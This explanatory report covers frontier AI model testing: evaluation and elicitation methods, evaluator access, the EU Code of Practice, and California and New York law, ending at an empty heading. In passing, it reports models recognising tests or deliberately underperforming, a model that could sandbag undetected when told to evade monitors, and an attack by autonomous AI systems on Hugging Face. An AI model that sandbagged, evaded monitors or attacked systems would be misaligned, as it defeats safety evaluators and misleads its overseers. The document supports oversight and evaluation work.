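# Who tests frontier AI models: developer self-assessment and state testing in the EU, the US, the UK and China

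## What a model test can show and who may run it

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The abilities that make them useful, such as writing software or reasoning about chemistry, could also help someone break into a computer network or build a weapon. Developers therefore test their models for dangerous abilities, usually before release, and several governments have begun to require such tests or run their own. These governments differ over who should do the testing. A developer, an outside organisation or a state may test the same model, and each learns different things about it.

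In *self-assessment*, a developer designs, runs and reports tests of its own model. In *state testing*, a government body or experts it appoints test a model. Some states have the legal power to do this, while others depend on *voluntary access*, where a developer lets a government body test a model without being legally required to. An *independent evaluator* is an organisation separate from both the developer and the state that tests a model.

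The developer knows the most about its model because it has every saved version, the training data and the engineers who built it. But it also has a release date to meet and competitors to keep up with. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, describes internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early. An independent evaluator has no product to ship, but it sees only what the developer agrees to show.

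In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, counts the use of national security information among the advantages of state testers. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, also considers outside testers particularly valuable for classified subjects. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can hire and keep enough specialists, and would rather have private auditors do most of the work under public supervision. Several of them work at organisations that already test models for developers, and so have a stake in this arrangement.

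Anthropic argued in a Risk Report that its model Claude Opus 4.6 carried a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, reviewed the argument using non-public material from the company and judged the evidence inadequate. It still agreed with the conclusion because other evidence, including its own test results, had appeared since the model's release. If METR was right, outside readers who had only Anthropic's report lacked good grounds for believing its conclusion, even though the conclusion was correct.

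### The parts of a dangerous capability evaluation

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. It consists of a set of tasks, a way of running the model on them, a score, and a judgement about what the score means for risk.

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model could enable a criminal with little training to break into a small company's network. The tester cannot attack real companies, so they build forty practice networks (ten easy, twenty medium, ten hard) and hide in each a short string of text that anyone who gets in far enough can read. Security professionals train on such puzzles, called "capture the flag", and UK AISI uses the format extensively.

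Next, the tester runs the model. A language model by itself only produces text, so the tester connects it to software, called "scaffolding", that lets it run commands, read the results and try again. The tester also chooses the instructions, the number of commands and the number of attempts. Here the model gets 200 commands and five attempts at each network, and needs to succeed only once.

Scoring is simple here because a program can check whether the model has produced the right string. The model gets into fifteen of the forty networks, including nine easy ones, six medium ones and none of the hard ones. Scoring is harder in other fields. For open-ended questions, UK AISI has experts write a marking scheme, uses another language model to grade the answers, and calibrates that model's grades against human experts' grades.

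The model got into fifteen of the forty networks, but that result must be compared with something before it can indicate risk. As a baseline, experienced professionals with a day for each network get into thirty. The tester also set a threshold in advance, deciding that a model able to get into two or more of the hard networks, which resemble the defences of a real small company, would spare the criminal the need for a skilled accomplice. The model got into none of the hard networks, so the tester judges it to be below the threshold.

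Now a second team runs the same model on the same networks, with 2,000 commands and better hacking tools, and the model gets into three of the hard ones. The same model is now over the threshold. *Elicitation* is the work of drawing out a model's full ability with prompts, tools, extra training and repeated attempts, and a low score is only as reliable as the elicitation behind it. Before February 2025, UK AISI wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to come near what a motivated attacker might achieve. Elicitation can also make a score too high if a team tunes its prompts on the same networks it uses for scoring, so the institute keeps separate tasks for the two stages.

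Inferring risk from a test score depends more on judgement than on measurement. The practice networks in the example have no staff watching for intruders, as a real company might. UK AISI also found that performance varied greatly between branches of cyber security, so a model that does poorly at network intrusion may still be good at, for example, finding flaws in software. The institute considered the science too young for a test result to serve as a certificate of safety.

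### Levels of access

How much a tester can learn depends on what the developer provides. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes access to the model, information about it, and time to test it.

**The public interface.** At the shallowest level, the tester has the same access as an ordinary customer. Testing starts after release, too late to influence it, and the tester can use the model only with its *safeguards* on. These are the refusal training, filters and monitoring that stop users from reaching a harmful capability. If the model declines to attack twenty-five of the forty practice networks, its score is low, but the tester still does not know whether the model could have broken into them. Usage limits may also prevent the tester from repeating tasks often enough to get a reliable figure.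 Brundage and colleagues report that most outside evaluators had no more access than this at the end of 2025.

A developer can switch off the filters and give testers a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the training that teaches it to refuse. UK AISI considers it important to have both this version and the release version, since testers need the first to measure the model's dangers and the second to measure its safeguards. OpenAI reports that outside cybersecurity and biosafety testers worked on its models both with and without safeguards.

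**A pre-release checkpoint.** A *checkpoint* is a saved version of a model, and a tester who gets one before release can still affect what the public receives. Testers usually have little time, though. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, recorded that outside assessors received early checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5, but none had more than three weeks of continuous access before release. Charnock and colleagues note that UK AISI and the independent evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The drawback of a longer window is that the developer may keep changing the model while the tester works.

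Even a long testing period before release may start too late, because developers use new models internally first, often long before the public sees them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught that year's attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development.

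**The model's written reasoning.** Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and developers often withhold the raw text from customers. A tester can learn from the raw text why the model failed on the ten hard networks. The model may have misunderstood the task, found the weakness but run out of commands, recognised that it was being tested, or held back on purpose. Apollo Research (2026) describes reading the reasoning as a primary way to notice that a model has recognised a test. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to the reasoning of their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

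**Internal parameters.** The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that a model learns in training, and testers can have different degrees of access to them. A tester who can see the probability the model gives to each possible next word can estimate its performance with far fewer runs. One who can train the model further can check whether a little extra training brings out a skill that prompting missed. A tester with full access can also examine the activity inside the network as it runs. Charnock and colleagues expect full access to give the most accurate results but also to carry the greatest risk of theft. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried it on a closed model. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping the weights on their own servers and letting testers work through a controlled connection. These precautions serve no purpose for an *open-weight model*,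 whose parameters anyone can download, and any tester with enough computing power can have full access to it.

**The developer's records and staff.** Testers can learn about the company as well as the model from logs of internal tests, notes of release decisions and conversations with engineers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team, intended to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations that would work on tighter terms. A safety researcher told NPR for *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of them can read the company's internal messages. One of the four, the research nonprofit Transluce, may request more access during its assessment, and OpenAI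 decides whether to grant it, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

The public sees less of the evidence than the evaluator does. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Deep access of one kind also does not make up for limited access of another. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. A tester who can only put questions to the model will struggle to find one, even with the entire training dataset.

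### Five questions for any testing arrangement

Test results support some claims about a model much better than others. Five questions bring out what a given tester can and cannot establish:

1. Can the tester show that the model has a dangerous capability?
2. Can the tester show that the model lacks one?
3. Can the tester show that the tested version is the released one?
4. Can the tester show that the safeguards hold?
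5. Can the tester show that the developer ran the tests it reports?

Showing that a model has a capability is relatively easy. If a model retrieves the string from one of the hard networks, that is strong evidence no matter who ran the test. Another team can try to repeat the run, sometimes using only a customer account. People can still dispute whether the task resembles real harm.

Showing that a model lacks a capability is far harder, because weak elicitation can explain any failure, and five failed attempts do not rule out a success on the fiftieth. A tester who can only send prompts cannot cover the range of possible inputs, so the result depends on which techniques they tried. An honest report of a negative finding therefore includes the test conditions. Brundage and colleagues give an example: within a three-week evaluation through the interface, the auditors found no evidence that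 the system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. That is a much weaker claim than "the model cannot do it", though press releases tend to blur the two.

A tester who studied a checkpoint in May does not automatically know whether the developer released the same version in June. Even if the parameters are identical, the developer can change the filters, the standing instructions, the tools the model may use, or the rules that send some requests to a different model, and any of these changes can alter what users can do with it. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors build a statistical signature of the model they tested and use it to check the one in public use. Without a check of this kind, the tester has to rely on the developer's word that the two match.

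Tests of safeguards are asymmetric in the same way as tests of capabilities. One successful bypass proves that a safeguard has a weakness, but a week of failed attempts shows only that those testers did not find one in that time. Testers also need access to the same safeguards that users will encounter, and knowing how the filters work helps them choose what to attack. Testing a helpful-only model, however thoroughly, does not show how well the safeguards work.

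Testing the model alone cannot show that the developer ran the tests it reports. To check that, the tester has to read the company's records and repeat some of its work. Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much the auditors take on trust. In the lowest grade, which typically lasts a few weeks, auditors accept the company's statements largely at face value and cannot detect a gap between its documents and its practice. In the next, auditors spend months rerunning a sample of the company's own evaluations, at a cost that the paper loosely puts at a million dollars or more. They can catch a developer that reports only its favourable results, but would still miss a sophisticated fraud.

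Reviewers can find some errors by reading a developer's report carefully, without rerunning its tests. In its review of Anthropic's Risk Report, METR found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no" when summarising a staff survey.

### The arrangements in outline

Most regimes mix these kinds of testing. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess them and document the results, and it allows the AI Office, part of the European Commission, to evaluate models itself. California and New York rely on self-assessment. In Britain and the United States, AISI and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which belongs to the US standards agency NIST, test what developers choose to give them. Independent evaluators work under agreements with the developers, sometimes on the same model that a government body is testing. China requires both a self-assessment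 and a state test. A company that offers a generative AI service to the public must complete a *filing* with the Cyberspace Administration of China, and regulators test the model during the filing process.

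## Developer self-assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act makes the provider, the company that develops a model and places it on the European market, responsible for testing it. Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model and mainly requires technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. A provider can meet these requirements without testing the model for dangerous capabilities.

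Article 55 of the EU AI Act adds a duty to evaluate models, but only those with "systemic risk". These models match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones and could therefore cause large-scale harm, for example to public health or security. Their providers must evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The evaluation must include documented adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm. The article does not specify which tests to use, what score counts as a pass or what level of risk is too high.

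The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), published in July of that year, supplies much of the missing detail. Samwald, Bengio and other independent experts wrote its Safety and Security chapter. Companies that sign the Code can follow it to show that they comply with the Act, though the Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The legal duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later (*Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

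### One model through the steps

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and has published enough about it to show how the Code works in practice. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarises the company's rules for assessing risk, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives test results and the reasons for the release. The system card covers many of the same decisions as the report that the Code requires OpenAI to send to the AI Office, but it is a separate document.

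Under the Code, a company first writes a framework that sets out how it will assess risks and which risks it will accept. Its own management approves the framework, which must be final at least two weeks before release. The AI Office must receive an unredacted copy within five business days of that approval, so on the tightest schedule it has about a week to read the framework before the model is released. The company does not need the Office's approval to release the model.

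The company then identifies the risks. Every signatory must examine four:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour

OpenAI could not leave out any of the four mandatory risks. For other possible risks, such as those to privacy or democratic processes, the provider does a structured search and decides for itself which are systemic. OpenAI's framework covers only the mandatory four.

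The provider also chooses or designs the evaluations, within limits. It must try to draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could, so a company worried about criminal hackers cannot stop at a few simple prompts. Some testing must be open-ended, to catch abilities that nobody thought to look for. OpenAI concluded that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Such a finding is credible coming from the developer because it obliged OpenAI to tighten controls even on internal use of the model.

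The provider defines risk tiers that determine how a test result affects the model's release. The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The provider must also allow a safety margin, partly in case testing fails to bring out everything the model can do. OpenAI, for example, has three tiers for cyberattacks. A model in the lowest tier helps with known methods of attack. One in the middle tier lets small groups attack on a scale they could not otherwise manage. One in the highest tier can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems on its own.

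Astra seems to belong in the highest tier, since OpenAI describes the model and the tier in very similar terms. If so, the Code requires a fourth tier above it. The public summary does not contain one, though the full framework, which the AI Office can read, may. The gap is clearer for manipulation, one of the four mandatory risks. The Code lets providers replace tiers with other criteria only for risks outside those four, but OpenAI gives no tiers for manipulation, calls its approach "exploratory" and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

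The provider may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold or restrict the model or add safeguards, and then assess the risks again. A model that reaches a high tier can still be released with the safeguards the framework sets for that tier. OpenAI released Astra after strengthening its protections against harmful cyber actions and adding monitoring for misbehaviour whenever the model uses tools.

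Companies have some freedom to choose who makes that judgement internally. The Code requires providers to assign responsibility for managing, monitoring and overseeing risk, and one way to comply is to bar the executive who monitors risk from also running research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a checklist for assigning these responsibilities. At OpenAI, the board of the Irish subsidiary oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that assesses the safety of proposed releases.

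Finally, the provider sends the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report. The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice requires the report to justify why the risks are acceptable and to state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The report must also contain all the evaluation results relevant to the risks, explain how the testers ran and scored each test, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The Office can ask for more. The samples help the Office spot a careless grader or a badly built task, but the provider draws them, so they are weak protection against a company that wants to mislead.

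The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider can send an interim report by then and the full report up to 15 business days later. The interim report gives the provider's reasons for releasing the model but need not include the test results, so the Office may first see those results three weeks after the public starts using the model. Providers must also update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, unless, for example, a model's capabilities have not changed.

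The point at which a model reaches the market is open to some dispute. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) treats a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. An exception for purely internal uses does not cover models with systemic risk. OpenAI's framework applies to internally deployed models only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight.

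### When outsiders must test

With two exceptions, a signatory to the Code must ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the model for systemic risk, in addition to running its own evaluations. Samwald and colleagues define an independent evaluator as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider and reaches its conclusions free of the provider's control. A qualified evaluator has expertise in the risk and in model evaluation, suitable information security, and an agreement to protect any commercial secrets it needs to see.

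The first covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one, known as the safe reference model. Three conditions must hold:

1. The provider has gone through the risk identification step and foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant lightweight benchmark, apart from a negligible margin of error. The provider may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
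3. The provider knows of no difference between the models, for instance in architecture or safeguards, that it could reasonably foresee materially increasing the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has materially increased.

The provider must know enough about the reference model and have no reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable. The model must also either have gone through the Code's full process, including submission of a Model Report to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code was published. A provider can therefore use an older model that was never assessed under the Code as the standard of safety.

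The second exception applies when the provider fails to appoint qualified evaluators. The provider must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. It must then account for the extra uncertainty from having no outside test when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. A provider that uses either exception must justify this in the Model Report.

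OpenAI calls Astra a "significant step up" in cyber abilities, so it could hardly have claimed that the model was similar to an earlier one in that respect. A smaller or cheaper model released a few months later might qualify for the similarity exception, and the provider would make the comparison itself. Providers would find it harder to argue that no qualified evaluator exists. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the AI Office selected 20 organisations for a July 2026 workshop on scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence, partly for their experience in evaluating such models.

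The Code generally requires outside evaluation, but OpenAI's public framework is looser. The company writes that it "may" seek input from outside experts, including independent evaluators. OpenAI did use outside testers for Astra, including Gray Swan, a company that tests how well AI systems resist attacks such as malicious instructions hidden in web pages and documents.

The first draft of the Code gave the state a larger part by naming the AI Office among the possible testers before deployment, according to The Decoder's article *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft*. The final rule on outside evaluation leaves the provider to find and appoint the testers. After release, providers must give independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe. Providers may normally delay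 publication of the findings by no more than 30 business days.

### Companies that did not sign

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, that signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and the large Chinese developers have not signed either, according to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

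A company that refuses to sign the code must still comply with the Act. If the provider of a model with systemic risk follows neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard, Article 55 requires it to "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". Meta therefore still has to evaluate any such model and document adversarial testing. It also has to persuade the Commission that its own method is adequate, while a signatory can point to steps the Commission has already accepted. But a non-signatory has not promised to use outside evaluators or to send a Model Report by the release date. To fault it for omitting either, the Commission would have to find that its substitute fell short of Article 55 itself.

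### Choices that look like measurements

A signatory chooses its own tests, defines its own risk tiers and decides when it has tested enough, and the AI Office reads its account. Maria Federica Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that the Office lacks evidence it needs about the value judgements in safety testing, such as what counts as safe and when an evaluation is conclusive. Providers do not have to disclose these as judgements, she writes, so they pass for technical facts that nobody can contest.

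Her clearest example comes from Astra, which refuses many dangerous requests, so a tester measuring its abilities must decide how to score refusals. OpenAI counts them as successes, on the assumption that the model could have done the task. In the example of the forty practice networks, suppose the model breaks into fifteen, refuses to attack ten and fails on the rest. It scores fifteen if refusals count as failures and twenty-five if they count as successes. If two of the ten were hard networks, this choice alone moves the model across the danger threshold. OpenAI's rule is the more cautious one, but it can distort comparisons between models. The LessWrong commentary *GPT-6 Astra* suggests that the rule probably accounts for a few large jumps in Astra's scores.

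Martino Lena's next example is a judgement about risk. OpenAI reported that Astra's written reasoning had become harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The model could deliberately underperform in tests without detection when instructed to evade the monitors. OpenAI released it anyway, relying mainly on evidence that it was better aligned, meaning less inclined to break rules. Better science would not settle how much monitoring a company may give up in exchange for better behaviour. As a case of corporate discretion, she cites Anthropic, which withheld its model Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI before release, then committed days later to embedding outside evaluators.

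She proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points in a model's lifecycle where such judgements arise, without prescribing the right answers. Providers would record what they decided at each point and why, and the Office could compare these records and ask outliers to explain themselves.

Part of this argument needs qualifying, because the Code already obliges providers to describe their scoring and elicitation for each evaluation, justify their tiers, and keep a record of key decisions for the Office. OpenAI's refusal rule would have to appear in a Model Report, and Martino Lena found all her examples in public documents. Her case is stronger on comparison, because each provider describes its choices in its own terms and level of detail, and the Office cannot easily see that one company counts refusals as successes and another does not. The Code also has no general rule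 for when to stop testing. Its guideline of 20 business days helps with the schedule but does not define when the evidence is sufficient.

The argument for self-assessment is that developers know their models better than outsiders do and can act faster. To compare Astra with its predecessor, OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its internal use, and Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. An outside tester does not have such a collection of real work. OpenAI also recognised during development that Astra might reach the company's most serious cyber level, and it paused internal work that did not meet its new controls. Anthropic argues for giving selected evaluators access because it cannot publish everything relevant to safety without helping malicious actors or competitors.

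These are good reasons for developers to run many of the tests. They are weaker reasons for letting developers decide how much risk is acceptable, since knowing a model well does not qualify a company to decide what dangers the public should bear. The Code lets providers do both, but it limits their discretion over acceptable risk by requiring written tiers, safety margins and a justification, and by making them log and explain every change to their frameworks.

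### How the companies' frameworks compare

AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a commentary published the week the Code appeared, predicted that the Code would push developers towards measurably safer practices. Some evidence supports this. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks as the European and American deadlines approached. But it also found that the frameworks had "weak teeth", sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clear authority to decide. Over the same period, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if danger grew.

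The institute's panel of seven experts graded nine companies on public evidence up to June 2026 and on survey answers from the companies that replied. The table lists two of the panel's grades alongside the companies' positions on the Code's safety chapter.

| Company | Signed the safety chapter | Risk assessment | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C+ |
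| Google DeepMind | Yes (Google) | C+ | C |
| Meta | No | D+ | C- |
| xAI | Yes | D- | D |
| Z.ai | No | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | No | F | F |
| Mistral | Yes | F | F |

Signing does not guarantee a good grade. Meta, which did not sign, did better than two signatories, and Mistral, a signatory, came last overall. The comparison is a little unfair to Mistral, because the panel could judge only the information available to it, and the chapter applies only to companies that have a model with systemic risk.

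Other studies also look at what companies promise. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares companies' existing commitments and practices with the measures in the Code's third draft. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, scores twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which the researchers said may be natural in a young field, but they also found many commitments too vague for an outsider to predict a company's decision or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outside checks on whether developers follow their frameworks remain limited, partly because no standardised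 external audit exists.

Model Reports would allow a better comparison because they contain test results and the reasons for particular releases, but only the AI Office receives them in full. Providers must publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. The Office can also demand further documents. Its first requests, on 24 August 2026, included extra questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

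## Developer self-assessment under California and New York law

California and New York also leave testing to the developer, but they require less than the EU's Code of Practice does. Their laws make a company publish its own safety rules and penalise it for breaking them. Neither state prescribes particular evaluations, requires outside testers or has a public body that runs its own tests.

### How California's SB 53 works

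California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader frontier AI bill in 2024. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he objected that it based strict standards on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model would operate in high-risk settings. In September 2025 he signed a narrower law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have used, or plan to use, more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model.

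The law is concerned with "catastrophic risk", which the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
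- evade the control of its developer or user

This definition does not cover the criminal in the earlier example, who uses a model to break into a small company's network, because a person is directing the attack and the damage would be far below $1 billion. The list also leaves out the manipulation of people's beliefs, which signatories to the EU Code must assess.

The act requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer sets the capability thresholds that mark a model as dangerous, which safeguards it applies, how it reviews test results before a release, and how it uses third parties to assess risk. The act sets no minimum standard for any of these topics, so a framework that described very little third-party testing would seem to satisfy the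 wording as well as one that described a lot.

Companies can also change their frameworks, and nothing in the act stops them from loosening a threshold. A company that makes a material change has 30 days afterward to publish the new version and its reasons.

A company must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and state how far third-party evaluators took part. A company that used no outside evaluators can comply by disclosing that. The report can form part of a system card, which the leading developers were already publishing. The EU's Model Report is much fuller, but developers send it to the AI Office, while the Californian summaries are public. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive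 material if they describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

A company needs no transparency report for a model it uses only internally. Instead, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of the catastrophic risks from internal use. It does this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. The act gives the Office no right to examine the model or repeat a test.

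SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about a company's compliance with its framework, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that invented test results would be breaking the law, but the state could act only if the fabrication were discovered. Only the state Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

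### Employees as the check on false reports

A developer's own employees are the people most likely to notice an invented result. Under SB 53, a developer may not punish a "covered employee" for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or use contracts to prevent such disclosures. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and report the disclosures made through it to their officers and directors every quarter.

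These protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments for narrowing eligibility. An engineer outside the safety teams who found a falsified score would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves intact.

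An earlier version of the bill would have required annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The audits would have started in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. A later Assembly analysis lists the removal of the audits among the changes that the bill's supporters made to address opponents' concerns.

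### New York's RAISE Act

New York similarly narrowed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to amend it. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, quotes her complaint that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

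The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats much of SB 53 almost word for word. It has the same definition of catastrophic risk, the same published framework and release report, and the same ban on false statements. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, an earlier version would have required a third party to review a company's safety plan and stopped companies from firing employees who raised concerns. It would also have given the state's Attorney General access to the unredacted plan. The final text does not require outside review and has no whistleblower section.

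New York's main addition is a dedicated office in its Department of Financial Services. The table shows how the two acts differ.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer knows, or has good reason to believe, that one has occurred |
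| Summaries of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or on a schedule the office agrees to |
| Registration | None | Disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years, naming the company's main owners |
| Whistleblower rules in the act | Yes | No |
| Power to add reporting duties | No general power | Yes, by regulation |

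The New York office's power to write regulations could matter most in the long run. For example, the office may consider requiring companies to send it their frameworks or to provide more information after an incident. Large developers fund the office through a levy, so it does not depend entirely on the state budget. But the act mentions only reporting and publication requirements, and does not give the office the power to test models.

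### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Both acts require a company to follow its own published framework, so an outsider can compare the framework with the release report and look for a mismatch. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, did this in February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect.

OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* describes it as the first launch that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which sets the company's risk levels and the safeguards for each. OpenAI did this as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold. According to Fortune (2026), the protections OpenAI listed included safety training, automated monitoring and restricted access to the most advanced abilities.

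The Midas Project's complaint concerned safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI's framework also requires these safeguards when a model's cybersecurity risk is High, to prevent it from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true capabilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI released the model without these safeguards and so broke a commitment that SB 53 made legally binding.

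OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It had explained in the system card that it required the extra safeguards only when High cybersecurity risk occurred together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy, citing indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. It acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability.

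Critics rejected both parts of this defence. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the relevant documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. The group added that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

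The California Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. Members of the public who file a complaint of this kind have no right to a ruling, because only the Attorney General can bring a case under SB 53.

Outsiders could check part of the dispute without access to the model. Anyone could read the framework, see that OpenAI had treated the model as High, and look in the system card for the safeguards. A court could settle the argument about wording by reading the documents. Nobody outside OpenAI could settle the argument about autonomy that way, because it depended on the company's own tests and its experts' judgement. A state tester with access to the model could have run longer tasks and published the results, but California had no such tester.

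OpenAI's admission of ambiguity may not be a defense under SB 53. The law excuses a misleading statement if it was reasonable and made in good faith, but it has no such exception for a company that fails to follow its framework. A court that accepted the Midas Project's reading could therefore find a violation even if OpenAI sincerely believed its own. The company's safest response would be to write a looser framework next time. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the law's demands a low floor because a company can choose its own plan and change it as needed. SaferAI's researchers found vague commitments in companies' frameworks. Such commitments are harder for a state to enforce than precise ones, so the law may favor companies that make vaguer commitments.

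### Self-assessment at OpenAI in autumn 2026

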